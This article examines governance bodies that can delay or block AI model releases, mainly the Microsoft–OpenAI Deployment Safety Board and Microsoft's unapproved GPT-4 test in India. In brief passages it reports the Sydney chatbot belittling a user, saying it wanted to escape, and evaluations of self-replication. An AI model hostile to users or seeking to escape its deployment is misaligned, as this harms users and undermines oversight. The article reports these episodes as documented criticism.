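# Outside bodies with authority to delay or block AI model releases

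## Who decides on a model release, and what powers an outside body can hold

A few bodies partly or wholly outside an AI company's management have some say over whether the company releases a new model. The best known are the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs jointly with Microsoft, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a trust that elects members of its board, and comparable arrangements exist, or once existed, at Google DeepMind and in government. The powers of these bodies range from hearing about a launch to forbidding it.

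A release makes a model available to people outside the company that built it, whether everyone, selected customers, or users in a live test. Internal deployment means use of the model by the company's own staff, before or without a release.

Most of the concern is with frontier AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. These abilities can appear unexpectedly, and once a model is widely used, its developer struggles to prevent misuse or keep the abilities from spreading. The paper therefore recommends that a risk assessment determine whether and how a company deploys a model, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to no release. This recommendation leaves open who reads the assessment and who makes the decision.

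### The normal release decision

At most developers, management decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, describes how the company tests models and decides on release. It sets risk thresholds in advance for three kinds of danger: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too.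 OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, it judged that its Astra model could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, which might include laboratory work or outside experts trying to get dangerous help from the model. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also receives a second report on how severe harm could occur, what safeguards are in place against it and how much risk remains. The group may then recommend release,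 ask for more evidence, or propose different safeguards or conditions.

The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including any decision to accept the remaining risk. Management also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the group, which under the policy has no ability to "filibuster". Above management, the SSC can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order another course. The board therefore normally acts after management has decided.

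Other developers have different bodies in the middle of this chain. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier AI Governance Board at the Abu Dhabi company G42 consists of the company's chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. All four members hold company posts, although the name suggests a board of directors. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists internal and external oversight among the things such policies tend to promise, but this can mean anything from a yearly review to a veto.

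Companies also seldom decide on a release all at once. In a staged release, a company might give a model to a few testers, then to chosen customers, then to the public, watching for abuse at each step. OpenAI lists staged release among its possible safeguards. This can make it unclear which step needs an outside body's agreement, since a product team may consider a small live test an experiment rather than a release.

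Developers usually publish a system card with a major launch, a document describing the model's abilities, its risks, the tests and the safeguards. OpenAI's policy commits it to publishing the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for deploying, but does not list the SSC's view of the release among the items to be published. A reader can therefore learn a good deal about a model from its system card without learning whether anyone outside management agreed to its release.

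A model can also be dangerous before it is released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's precautions between research, internal deployment and external deployment. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that building and testing stronger models internally carries growing risks of its own. An outside body with power only over release has no authority over research or internal deployment.

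### Seven powers

An outside body can hold any of the following powers, here in rough order of strength.

1. To be informed. The body sees test results and can ask questions. In November 2026 four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began work as "embedded" assessors under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their job is to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring, which gives them knowledge but not a vote.
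2. To advise. Management hears a recommendation and may ignore it. The Frontier Risk Council that OpenAI planned in late 2025 was to be of this kind, an advisory group of security practitioners, as Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, reported.
3. To delay. The body can hold a release back for a time, or until the company has dealt with a concern. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the SSC, along with the full board, authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". Much depends on who judges that they have been. If the body does, a delay can last indefinitely.
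4. To halt. A release proceeds unless the body steps in, but the body can stop it outright.
5. To approve. Nothing proceeds until the body says yes. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed such a right for an imagined US government project to build human-level AI: Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or disapprove key decisions, such as training a new model. A state licence to deploy, which Anderljung and colleagues considered, would put the same right in the hands of a public agency.
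6. To reverse. The body can undo a decision that management has already taken. This works tolerably for a model that runs on the company's own servers. It works badly once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone may have a copy.
7. To remove those who decide. A body that can dismiss the chief executive can in principle get any release decision it wants, at the price of a crisis.

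The ranking reflects what a body can do when management resists, but the strongest power is not always the most useful. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of that policy, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the board's explicit right to overrule management because it gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive. Strong powers can also go unused. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point to the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They regard a power to stop as only a claim until someone has exercised or tested it. But they do not score a body by its number of stops, because it may do its best work by changing decisions before a stop becomes necessary.

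Two of Rosenbacke and colleagues' analogies illustrate the difference between an approval right and a power to halt. The poll before a rocket launch is an approval right, because the controllers at every station must answer and one "no-go" holds the rocket on the ground. The cord on a Toyota production line is a power to halt, because work continues until a worker pulls it.

Suppose a company tests a new model on one per cent of its users in a single country, and the product team does not tell the safety body because it considers the model a minor update. If the body's approval is required, the company has broken its rules as soon as the test begins, and an investigator can establish this by checking whether the body signed off. If the body only has the power to halt a release, it cannot stop a test it does not know about, and the company may have broken no rule unless a separate one required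 it to give notice.

Whether an outside body has a right to approve releases or only a power to halt them, a developer can still release a model without its consent, unless engineers have built the sign-off into the launch system as a lock. An approval right changes who must act first and what counts as a breach. A power to halt is of little use unless the developer also has a duty to notify the body.

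### How far outside is outside?

A joint committee with a business partner, such as the DSB, includes people whom the developer does not employ, though the partner may well profit from the same models. Directors on a board committee do not report to the chief executive, but they owe duties to the organisation whose board they sit on. The SSC is one such committee, outside OpenAI's management but inside its corporate structure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, places the SSC on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. A trust like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from the investors, but it acts through the directors it elects, so it is a step further from any particular launch. A state agency is the furthest from the company, which cannot abolish it because its authority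 comes from law.

Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had yet described who outside the company can stop anything. OpenAI may be an exception, depending largely on whether a committee of its controlling nonprofit counts as part of the company. They judge an overseer's independence by who can dismiss it and who pays for it. Their model is NASA's practice of having a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that astronauts' lives depend on.

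Many outsiders fail that test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws on earlier research into audits to point out that many "external" assessments were hybrids in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. An assessor's independence from the company also doesn't determine its power over releases. The embedded assessors at OpenAI work for other organisations but have no vote on release, and the chief executive has the final say.

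### Why a company would give up discretion

If a company can change its safety policy whenever it likes, the policy shows customers and governments what management intends now, but they have to guess what management will do when a competitor is about to launch. OpenAI calls its *Preparedness Framework* a "living document", and management makes the final decision on proposed changes, as it does on other decisions. The policy also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. These terms are sensible enough, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

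A company's promise about model releases is harder to take back when someone else makes the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe three steps, each firmer than the last. A company can publish who holds which power, which it can do quickly and on its own. It can sign a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a release. A legislature can also make the arrangement law. As a precedent, they cite the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks before the United States had a central bank and suspended or expelled those that did not pass. Statutory regulation later replaced this system.

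An outside body with a veto can wrongly block a release, and it does not bear the lost revenue. It also needs to see confidential work, and its review takes time. The largest drawback is competitive, because a company that pauses while others carry on could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer, as Rosenbacke and colleagues concede. Companies will therefore probably give outside bodies information and advisory roles readily but vetoes rarely, or grant a veto with triggers so narrow that it never applies. An unusable veto is harder to detect than a missing one, because the body looks powerful on paper.

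### Five questions, and what counts as a bypass

The name of a body says little about its power. Five questions get closer.

1. Who sits on it? This includes who appoints the members, who pays them and who can dismiss them.
2. What triggers a review? OpenAI's policy covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but an incremental update only if its abilities have jumped unexpectedly. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the policy applies, so staff can determine what the board gets to consider.
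3. What happens if the body is silent? Under an approval right the release waits, and under a power to halt it goes ahead.
4. What does it get to see? *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites studies in which assessors who could examine only a model's outputs missed risks. A committee that relies on management's briefings has a similar difficulty.
5. What follows if the company bypasses it? The answer may be a fine, a breach of contract, an embarrassing news story or nothing.

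A release counts as a bypass, or a release without sign-off, if it meets three conditions. A rule in force at the time must have required the body's agreement for that particular release. The model must have reached people outside the company, even if only in a limited test. And the body must not have recorded its agreement by then; later approval does not change this. Internal deployment is not a bypass, however risky. Neither is a release that a body with only the power to halt knew about and did not halt. If such a body was entitled to notice and got none, the company has failed to notify it, which is a different fault but may be just as serious. If the people involved disagree about whether the body gave its approval, the release counts as disputed until someone produces the record.

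## The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board and the GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, on Bing users in India. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve such tests beforehand, but by most accounts it had not approved this one. Microsoft at first denied having used the model.

### How the board was supposed to work

The main public descriptions of the DSB date from 26 October 2023. The British government had asked AI companies about their safety policies ahead of its AI Safety Summit, and Microsoft and OpenAI answered separately. Microsoft (2023) traced the board's processes to 2021. It said the two companies had expected to need a thorough review before release and had set one up well before any law or public pledge required it.

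A model that reaches capability thresholds jointly defined by Microsoft and OpenAI goes to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft did not explain "downstream deployment", but it presumably includes building an OpenAI model into a Microsoft product such as Bing. Staff at both companies then prepare detailed documents for the board on how they identified, measured and addressed the model's risks. The work can include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders where the companies think these appropriate. The teams draw on Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. The review includes "capability discovery", which means finding out what the model can do.

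Microsoft then carries out a second review, without OpenAI, of the product that contains the model, because a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks. Microsoft gave the example of Bing's chatbot, for which it had used filters to catch harmful answers, standing instructions to steer the model, a cap on the length of conversations and a staged release. The second review cannot replace the joint one because OpenAI has no part in it.

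OpenAI described the same board in firmer language. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023) states that the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Microsoft mentioned only reviews, which might end in advice, whereas a board that approves decisions has a right of approval. Microsoft told readers to take the two papers together for a full account of how the companies deploy OpenAI's models, so it would be hard for Microsoft to reject the stronger wording. The words "by either party" put Microsoft's launches under the board as well as OpenAI's, which matters for what happened in India.

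The board deals only with deployment. OpenAI explained that the board has no say over earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain size or ability. OpenAI compared it to a responsible scaling policy, under which a company commits in advance to stricter safeguards as its models become more capable. Like such a policy, the board concentrated on the most capable systems and relied heavily on adversarial testing. It also explicitly considered alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend.

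The two papers give slightly different impressions of how many models the board had reviewed. Microsoft counted "several frontier models, including GPT-4" among them, while OpenAI called GPT-4 the first deployment that qualified. Both can be right if the other models came later in 2023. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the board had procedures for months, perhaps more than a year, before it had a model to apply them to, and the India test involved that first model. OpenAI added that it had learned valuable lessons from the GPT-4 review and would use them in designing its Preparedness Framework. Neither company mentioned India in describing the board.

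### What the companies left out

Neither company named any of the board's members, explained who appoints them, or disclosed the threshold or the voting rule. The voting rule matters because a veto for each partner would let either hold back the other's launch, whereas under majority voting a partner with fewer seats could only object. The companies also did not say whether a refusal would bind Microsoft or what would happen to a company that ignored one. Nor did they explain whether a test on a small number of users counts as deployment, or who has to tell the board about an upcoming launch.

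US Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan were still trying to find out some of this in August 2024, when they wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). They asked what the threshold was and how the board made decisions. They also requested a flowchart of OpenAI's review process, showing who could veto a product and when someone else could overrule the veto, and a detailed list of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols.

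Neither company mentioned any board members from outside the partnership, so at most the board could have one company review the other's launch plans. That review only works if the company that wants to launch brings its plan to the board.

Microsoft also had the means to deploy GPT-4 without the board's approval. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 paper that it shared the weights of its most powerful models with no one outside the company except Microsoft. A partner with the weights can run the model on its own servers without OpenAI's help. Neither company described a technical lock that would have kept GPT-4 out of Bing until the board agreed, so the board's authority depended on Microsoft choosing to seek its approval.

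### Complaints about Sydney

The chatbot Microsoft tested in India, code-named Sydney, predated GPT-4. Microsoft says it began testing a chat feature there in late 2020. Microsoft later said that OpenAI shared its next-generation model with the company in the summer of 2022, and that Microsoft began exploring how to build the model into Bing. That model appears to have been GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Any test of GPT-4 in India before the new Bing's launch must therefore have happened between the summer of 2022 and early 2023, and Warren and Trahan put it in 2022.

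On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta posted a conversation with Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. According to *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), the chatbot became rude after Gupta compared it with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called this a futile and desperate attempt. *Fortune*, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, though they resembled what many other users saw three months later.

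Microsoft does not seem to have understood the forum posts. According to Semafor, another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, and the customer service representative who replied was unsure whether the posts were about Bing.

The posts attracted attention only in February 2023, after Microsoft had launched the new Bing. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, published a conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and wrote that it loved Roose and wanted to escape the search engine. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data-mapping company Nomic, then found Gupta's post and concluded that Microsoft had tried the chatbot in India and Indonesia first. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* also treated the posts as evidence of a public test in November. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising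 and web services, had just written on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with no complaints, but later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases.

None of this shows which model Gupta was using. The date is consistent with GPT-4, as is the resemblance to the chatbot Microsoft launched in February, which ran on GPT-4. But an older model could also have produced hostile replies, and Microsoft had been testing older models in India for two years. Gupta's post is good evidence that Microsoft had a chatbot in front of Indian users in November 2022, but weaker evidence that the chatbot was GPT-4. It is not evidence of whether the DSB had approved anything.

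### Microsoft's denial and reversal

Microsoft gave its first public explanation that same month, when Caitlin Roulston, a spokesperson, told *The Verge* that Sydney was the old code name of a chat tool that ran on "earlier models", and that Microsoft had been testing it in India since late 2020. This was probably true of 2020, but she did not say which model Microsoft was using in late 2022, when Gupta complained, and readers would naturally have assumed that the new model was not involved. The omission may have been innocent, since Roulston was answering questions about Sydney, not the safety board.

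On 4 June 2024, Roose reported in the *New York Times* that a group of current and former OpenAI employees was warning about the company's conduct. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said that Microsoft had used GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told the newspaper that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4.

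In early June 2024, there was reason to doubt the claim. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written while Microsoft's denial still stood, noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that it concerned what "some employees believed". Kokotajlo had not taken part in the test, and Microsoft, which ran it, flatly contradicted the account.

Microsoft then reversed its position and confirmed the use of GPT-4 between 4 and 7 June 2024. Transformer, a weekly newsletter about AI, reported in its 7 June issue that Microsoft had denied the claim to the *Times* and then, after publication, admitted that Kokotajlo was telling the truth. Warren and Trahan described the same reversal in August 2024 and cited the *Times* article of 4 June, so the newspaper had evidently updated the article by August. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users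 knowing, report claims* (2026), the Indian outlet Madhyamam's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, wrongly places the confirmation after that investigation appeared in April 2026. Madhyamam probably mistook a retelling of the 2024 episode for a new admission.

Accounts also differ a little on how much Microsoft admitted. Madhyamam reports only an admission that GPT-4 had been tested on Bing in India. Warren and Trahan said Microsoft had also admitted that the test of an early GPT-4 took place "prior to safety approval". Transformer's report that Microsoft conceded Kokotajlo was telling the truth supports their account, because his complaint was about the missing approval. Microsoft's admission carries more weight than a critic's claim would, because the company had good reason to maintain its denial.

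It is unclear why Microsoft initially got it wrong. Shaw may have relied on the company's 2023 explanation, or on colleagues who did not know what the Bing team had run in India. Either mistake would reflect poorly on the record-keeping around a launch that a formal review was meant to document. If the DSB had held a file on the India test, Microsoft's press office could have checked it. A deliberate lie is also possible, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

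### How OpenAI's directors found out

OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the DSB, had the authority to question Altman about the test but learned of it by accident. According to an April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, an employee pulled aside Tasha McCauley, then a director, as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes this passage and also quotes Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, who recalled, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

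If staff were calling the India test "the breach" at the time, they already understood that someone had broken a rule, and Kokotajlo did not invent the idea afterwards. Hilton's recollection supports this and adds that OpenAI did little in response. However, both recollections were published more than three years after the event, and Hilton's remark is one researcher's impression of how the company reacted. OpenAI's management could still have complained privately to Microsoft's.

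Farrow and Marantz wrote that Microsoft had released "an early version of ChatGPT". This wording is imprecise because ChatGPT is OpenAI's product and Microsoft's confirmation was about GPT-4 in Bing. They also wrote that Microsoft had not completed a required safety review, which matches Kokotajlo's account.

The directors' ignorance shows a weakness in the arrangement that even a perfect voting rule would not have fixed. Neither company has said that the DSB had to report a missed approval to OpenAI's directors. The directors depended on Altman to tell them, and he had a partnership with Microsoft to protect. When they dismissed him in November 2023, they complained that he had lacked candour. Warren and Trahan mentioned the India test alongside the dismissal in their letter, but did not claim that the test had led to it.

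### The defences

The test in India was small compared with the launch in February 2023, and there are reasonable arguments for small tests. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the chatbot's strange behaviour was the kind of thing that would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president in charge of consumer marketing, told Axios that month that a company has to get a product out and test it with people, according to NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In its paper for the British summit, Microsoft listed gradual release among the measures that had made Bing's chatbot safer. Someone on the Bing team could honestly have regarded a trial in one country as a precaution rather than a release.

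The DSB's published trigger for review depended on what a model could do, and neither company mentioned an exemption for launches with a small audience. The review was supposed to come before the "first release", and the first people outside the companies to use a model are often a test group, so an exemption for tests would have let outsiders use models before the board had reviewed them. The 2022 rules may have contained one, since the companies have published only descriptions from 2023, but Microsoft does not appear to have cited it when the story broke.

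The test also failed as a way to find the product's faults, because that depends on the company reading what users report. Gupta described the new Bing's most notorious fault on Microsoft's own forum more than two months before the launch, and the company did not notice. A DSB review might not have caught the problem either, but it would at least have required the companies to write down the test's purpose and who would review the results.

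A related defence is that the model was not dangerous. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, came close to granting this in testimony in 2026. In *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, TechCrunch reported Campbell's view that the model posed no great risk but that the precedent mattered. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 suggest Campbell was right about the risk. Outside security experts found the model poor at building working attacks on software flaws. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit to which OpenAI gave early access, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources without human help. In tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, GPT-4 could save a user several hours of research, but OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone would not enable anyone to build such a weapon.

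These results describe the GPT-4 that OpenAI was testing, and the version in India may have differed. After seeing the experts' findings, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious requests for help with hacking, and Microsoft's early copy may not have had that training. More importantly, weighing most of this evidence would have been the board's job. A company that can skip a review because it believes the model is safe has made the judgement that the reviewers were supposed to make. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, made this point in August 2024 in a letter supporting a California bill on AI safety. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they conceded that this and other lapses had done no catastrophic harm, but attributed this to the absence of truly dangerous systems rather than to the companies' safety processes. That explanation would no longer have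 applied to a comparable test by late 2026, when OpenAI had rated a model Critical for cyberattacks.

Mowshowitz argues that the test had a lasting effect, because Sydney's behaviour entered the text on which developers train later models. The February launch probably contributed far more to this than the India test did, since Roose's conversation was on the front page of a national newspaper, while Gupta's complaint went unnoticed on a support forum.

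Another defence is that a predecessor of the DSB had approved the technology. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in October 2023 that the joint board's processes dated from 2021, since an older body should not have been needed by late 2022. Perhaps the companies set up the process in 2021 and gave the board its name and final form later. In that case the predecessor might have been essentially the same body, and its approval would count. But the approval would also have to cover the test in India. If it concerned the launch of the new Bing in February 2023, it came after Gupta's complaint and could not have authorised what Microsoft was doing in November. A dated record of the decision would resolve this, but Microsoft has not published one.

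The last defence is OpenAI's, that Microsoft was at fault, and it has considerable merit. Microsoft ran Bing, chose India and gave users access to the model. According to Madhyamam's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Something similar reportedly happened in the months that followed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly in putting GPT-4 into Bing, because it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. According to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), which summarised the report, Microsoft went ahead.

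But if OpenAI advised against the test, someone there knew it was planned. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. Both statements can be true only if the advice came from people below the leadership, or if OpenAI objected to a proposal and did not learn that Microsoft had carried it out. Madhyamam also got the date of Microsoft's confirmation wrong, so its account of who knew what deserves some caution.

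Kokotajlo and Saunders also blamed OpenAI. Their letter called the test a direct violation of "OpenAI's internal safety procedures" and listed it among reasons to distrust the company. This wording goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the rule was a joint one and Microsoft broke it. OpenAI's own failings were that it supplied the model without making sure Microsoft would wait for the safety board, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the directors what had happened. These were failings whether or not OpenAI opposed the test beforehand. If it did, Altman's silence is harder to explain, because Microsoft had disregarded a specific warning.

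### What is established

The India test meets the conditions for a bypass, unless the board's rules made an exception for limited tests. Microsoft admitted in June 2024 that the model had reached people outside both companies. Warren and Trahan's account of that admission, together with Kokotajlo's and the *New Yorker*'s, indicates that the board had not approved the model's use in the test beforehand. OpenAI described GPT-4 as a deployment that fell under the board's authority. Nobody has published the rules that were in force in 2022, so such an exception remains conceivable.

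Other parts of the story have less support.

| Claim | Main support | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft had a chatbot in public testing in India by November 2022 | User complaints on Microsoft's forum; Microsoft's statement of February 2023 | Established |
| The Indian tests used GPT-4 | Kokotajlo; Microsoft's reversal in June 2024 | Established |
| The board had not approved the test | Kokotajlo; Warren and Trahan's account of Microsoft's admission; the *New Yorker* | Well supported, though no board record is public |
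| Gupta was talking to GPT-4 | Timing, and similarity to later replies | Plausible |
| Altman did not tell the directors | McCauley's experience, as the *New Yorker* reported it | Rests mainly on one director |
| OpenAI largely ignored the breach | Hilton | One witness's impression |
| OpenAI advised against the test | Madhyamam's summary of the *New Yorker* | Second-hand |

It is unknown how many Indian users took part or how long Microsoft ran GPT-4 there. Either figure would help show whether this was a brief experiment or closer to a regional launch.

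No account of the episode mentions a penalty. Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's models and launched the new Bing a few months later. In its 2023 paper, Microsoft supported an internationally coordinated licensing regime for frontier models, under which a regulator would oversee how companies develop and deploy them. A licence would have given an authority outside the partnership a reason to ask about the test in India. Instead, only Microsoft and OpenAI could enforce the rule, which Microsoft had broken, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers and money.

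### Whether the board still exists

The DSB remained in place after the India test, at least for a while. On 31 July 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a group of senators that a Deployment Safety Board would approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. His wording was nearly the same as OpenAI's in 2023. This was two months after Microsoft's admission, and Warren and Trahan replied by asking whether OpenAI had changed its process since.

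A few months earlier, in April 2024, a Microsoft research group in Beijing published an open-source model and took it down within hours. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report in *The Information* that Microsoft required approval from "the company's Deployment Safety Board" before anyone published a model, and that the researchers had "accidentally missed" the safety test. It is unclear whether this was the joint board. The rule seems to have covered every model Microsoft published, whereas the joint board reviewed only models above a threshold, so Microsoft may have had an internal board of the same name. Either way, Microsoft responded differently than it did in India, noticing the missing approval almost at once and withdrawing the model.

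Other disputes over safety-board approval for features of GPT-4 and the later GPT-4 Turbo have since come to light, some through sworn testimony. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes such testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. These disputes date from 2022 and 2023 and do not show whether the board is working now.

The board's status has been uncertain since Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in October 2025. OpenAI had warned in 2023 that the board's role might change as it developed its Preparedness Framework, and the 2025 version of that policy leaves the final decision on a release to OpenAI's chief executive. The board could still operate alongside that process, as it did in 2023, or it could have lapsed without an announcement. If it has lapsed, Microsoft can still review the products it builds on OpenAI's models, but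 neither company would need the other's approval for a release.

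## Disputed safety-board approvals for GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI's directors found out about the India test by chance. Two other episodes involved disputes over what Sam Altman had told colleagues about the DSB. In the winter of 2022, he reportedly assured the directors that the DSB had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. In 2023, according to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, he told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go to the DSB. Murati has testified under oath that his statement was untrue.

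### The three GPT-4 enhancements

Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, published the first story in March 2025 in an excerpt from a book about Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Altman told the directors that the joint committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that the committee had approved only one.

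Neither that summary nor Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, which discusses the same article, names the enhancements, so it is hard to judge how serious the missing approvals were. A feature that lets a model operate other software, for example, carries different risks from one that makes it answer faster. Neither source reports whether OpenAI released the other two without approval. GPT-4 did not become public until March 2023, so the DSB may still have had time to review them. The chief executive allegedly gave the directors a false account of the DSB's decisions, but the episode is not a documented bypass of the DSB.

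That is serious enough, because the directors had little reason to question a launch that they thought the DSB had already approved.

Altman may have repeated in good faith what a subordinate told him, or believed that one approval covered all three features. He may also have lost track of what had been approved because the DSB's early procedures were loose. In a deposition for the 2026 trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). But if Altman was unsure, he should have checked before reassuring the directors.

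The evidence is good journalism but not proof. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, notes that Hagey interviewed dozens of insiders. Toner, or someone close to her, is a likely source for this story, and Toner voted to dismiss Altman and lost her seat when he returned. But the claim is specific, and OpenAI or Microsoft could refute it by producing the other two approvals, which neither appears to have done.

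Sworn testimony from Toner about the three enhancements would be stronger evidence, but coverage of her deposition concentrates on a broader complaint. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, quote her as saying that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. She described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the directors' oversight.

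Toner had made a similar complaint on a podcast in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she recalled that Altman could always find an innocuous-sounding explanation when the directors raised a concern, but that the four who dismissed him eventually stopped believing him. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Many of those arguments must have come down to one person's word against another's, but for the three enhancements Toner could compare Altman's statement with the DSB's decisions.

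### Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023, less than two weeks before the directors dismissed Altman. The dispute over the model's review became public through Hagey's article and later through a lawsuit that Musk had filed in 2024. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI business, claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose.

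On 6 May 2026, the jury watched a video of Murati's deposition. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) gives the fullest account of her testimony about the DSB. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and later became its chief strategy officer, and found "misalignment" between the two men's accounts. To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

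Peters does not name the model, but Hagey's article identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's lawyer referred to "the Turbo matter" when questioning another witness about the same dispute.

It is less clear whether Kwon told Murati that the model had to be reviewed or only that he had never given an opinion. Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's article says the head lawyer denied having said what Altman attributed to him, which fits either version. Altman's statement would be much harder to excuse if Kwon had told him that review was required than if Kwon had given a vague or heavily qualified answer, in which Altman might have heard what he wanted to hear. Murati spoke with both men, but her testimony does not place her in any conversation between them. She can establish that their accounts conflicted, but her belief that Altman's was false depends partly on Kwon's honesty and memory. Kwon does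 not appear to have given a public account.

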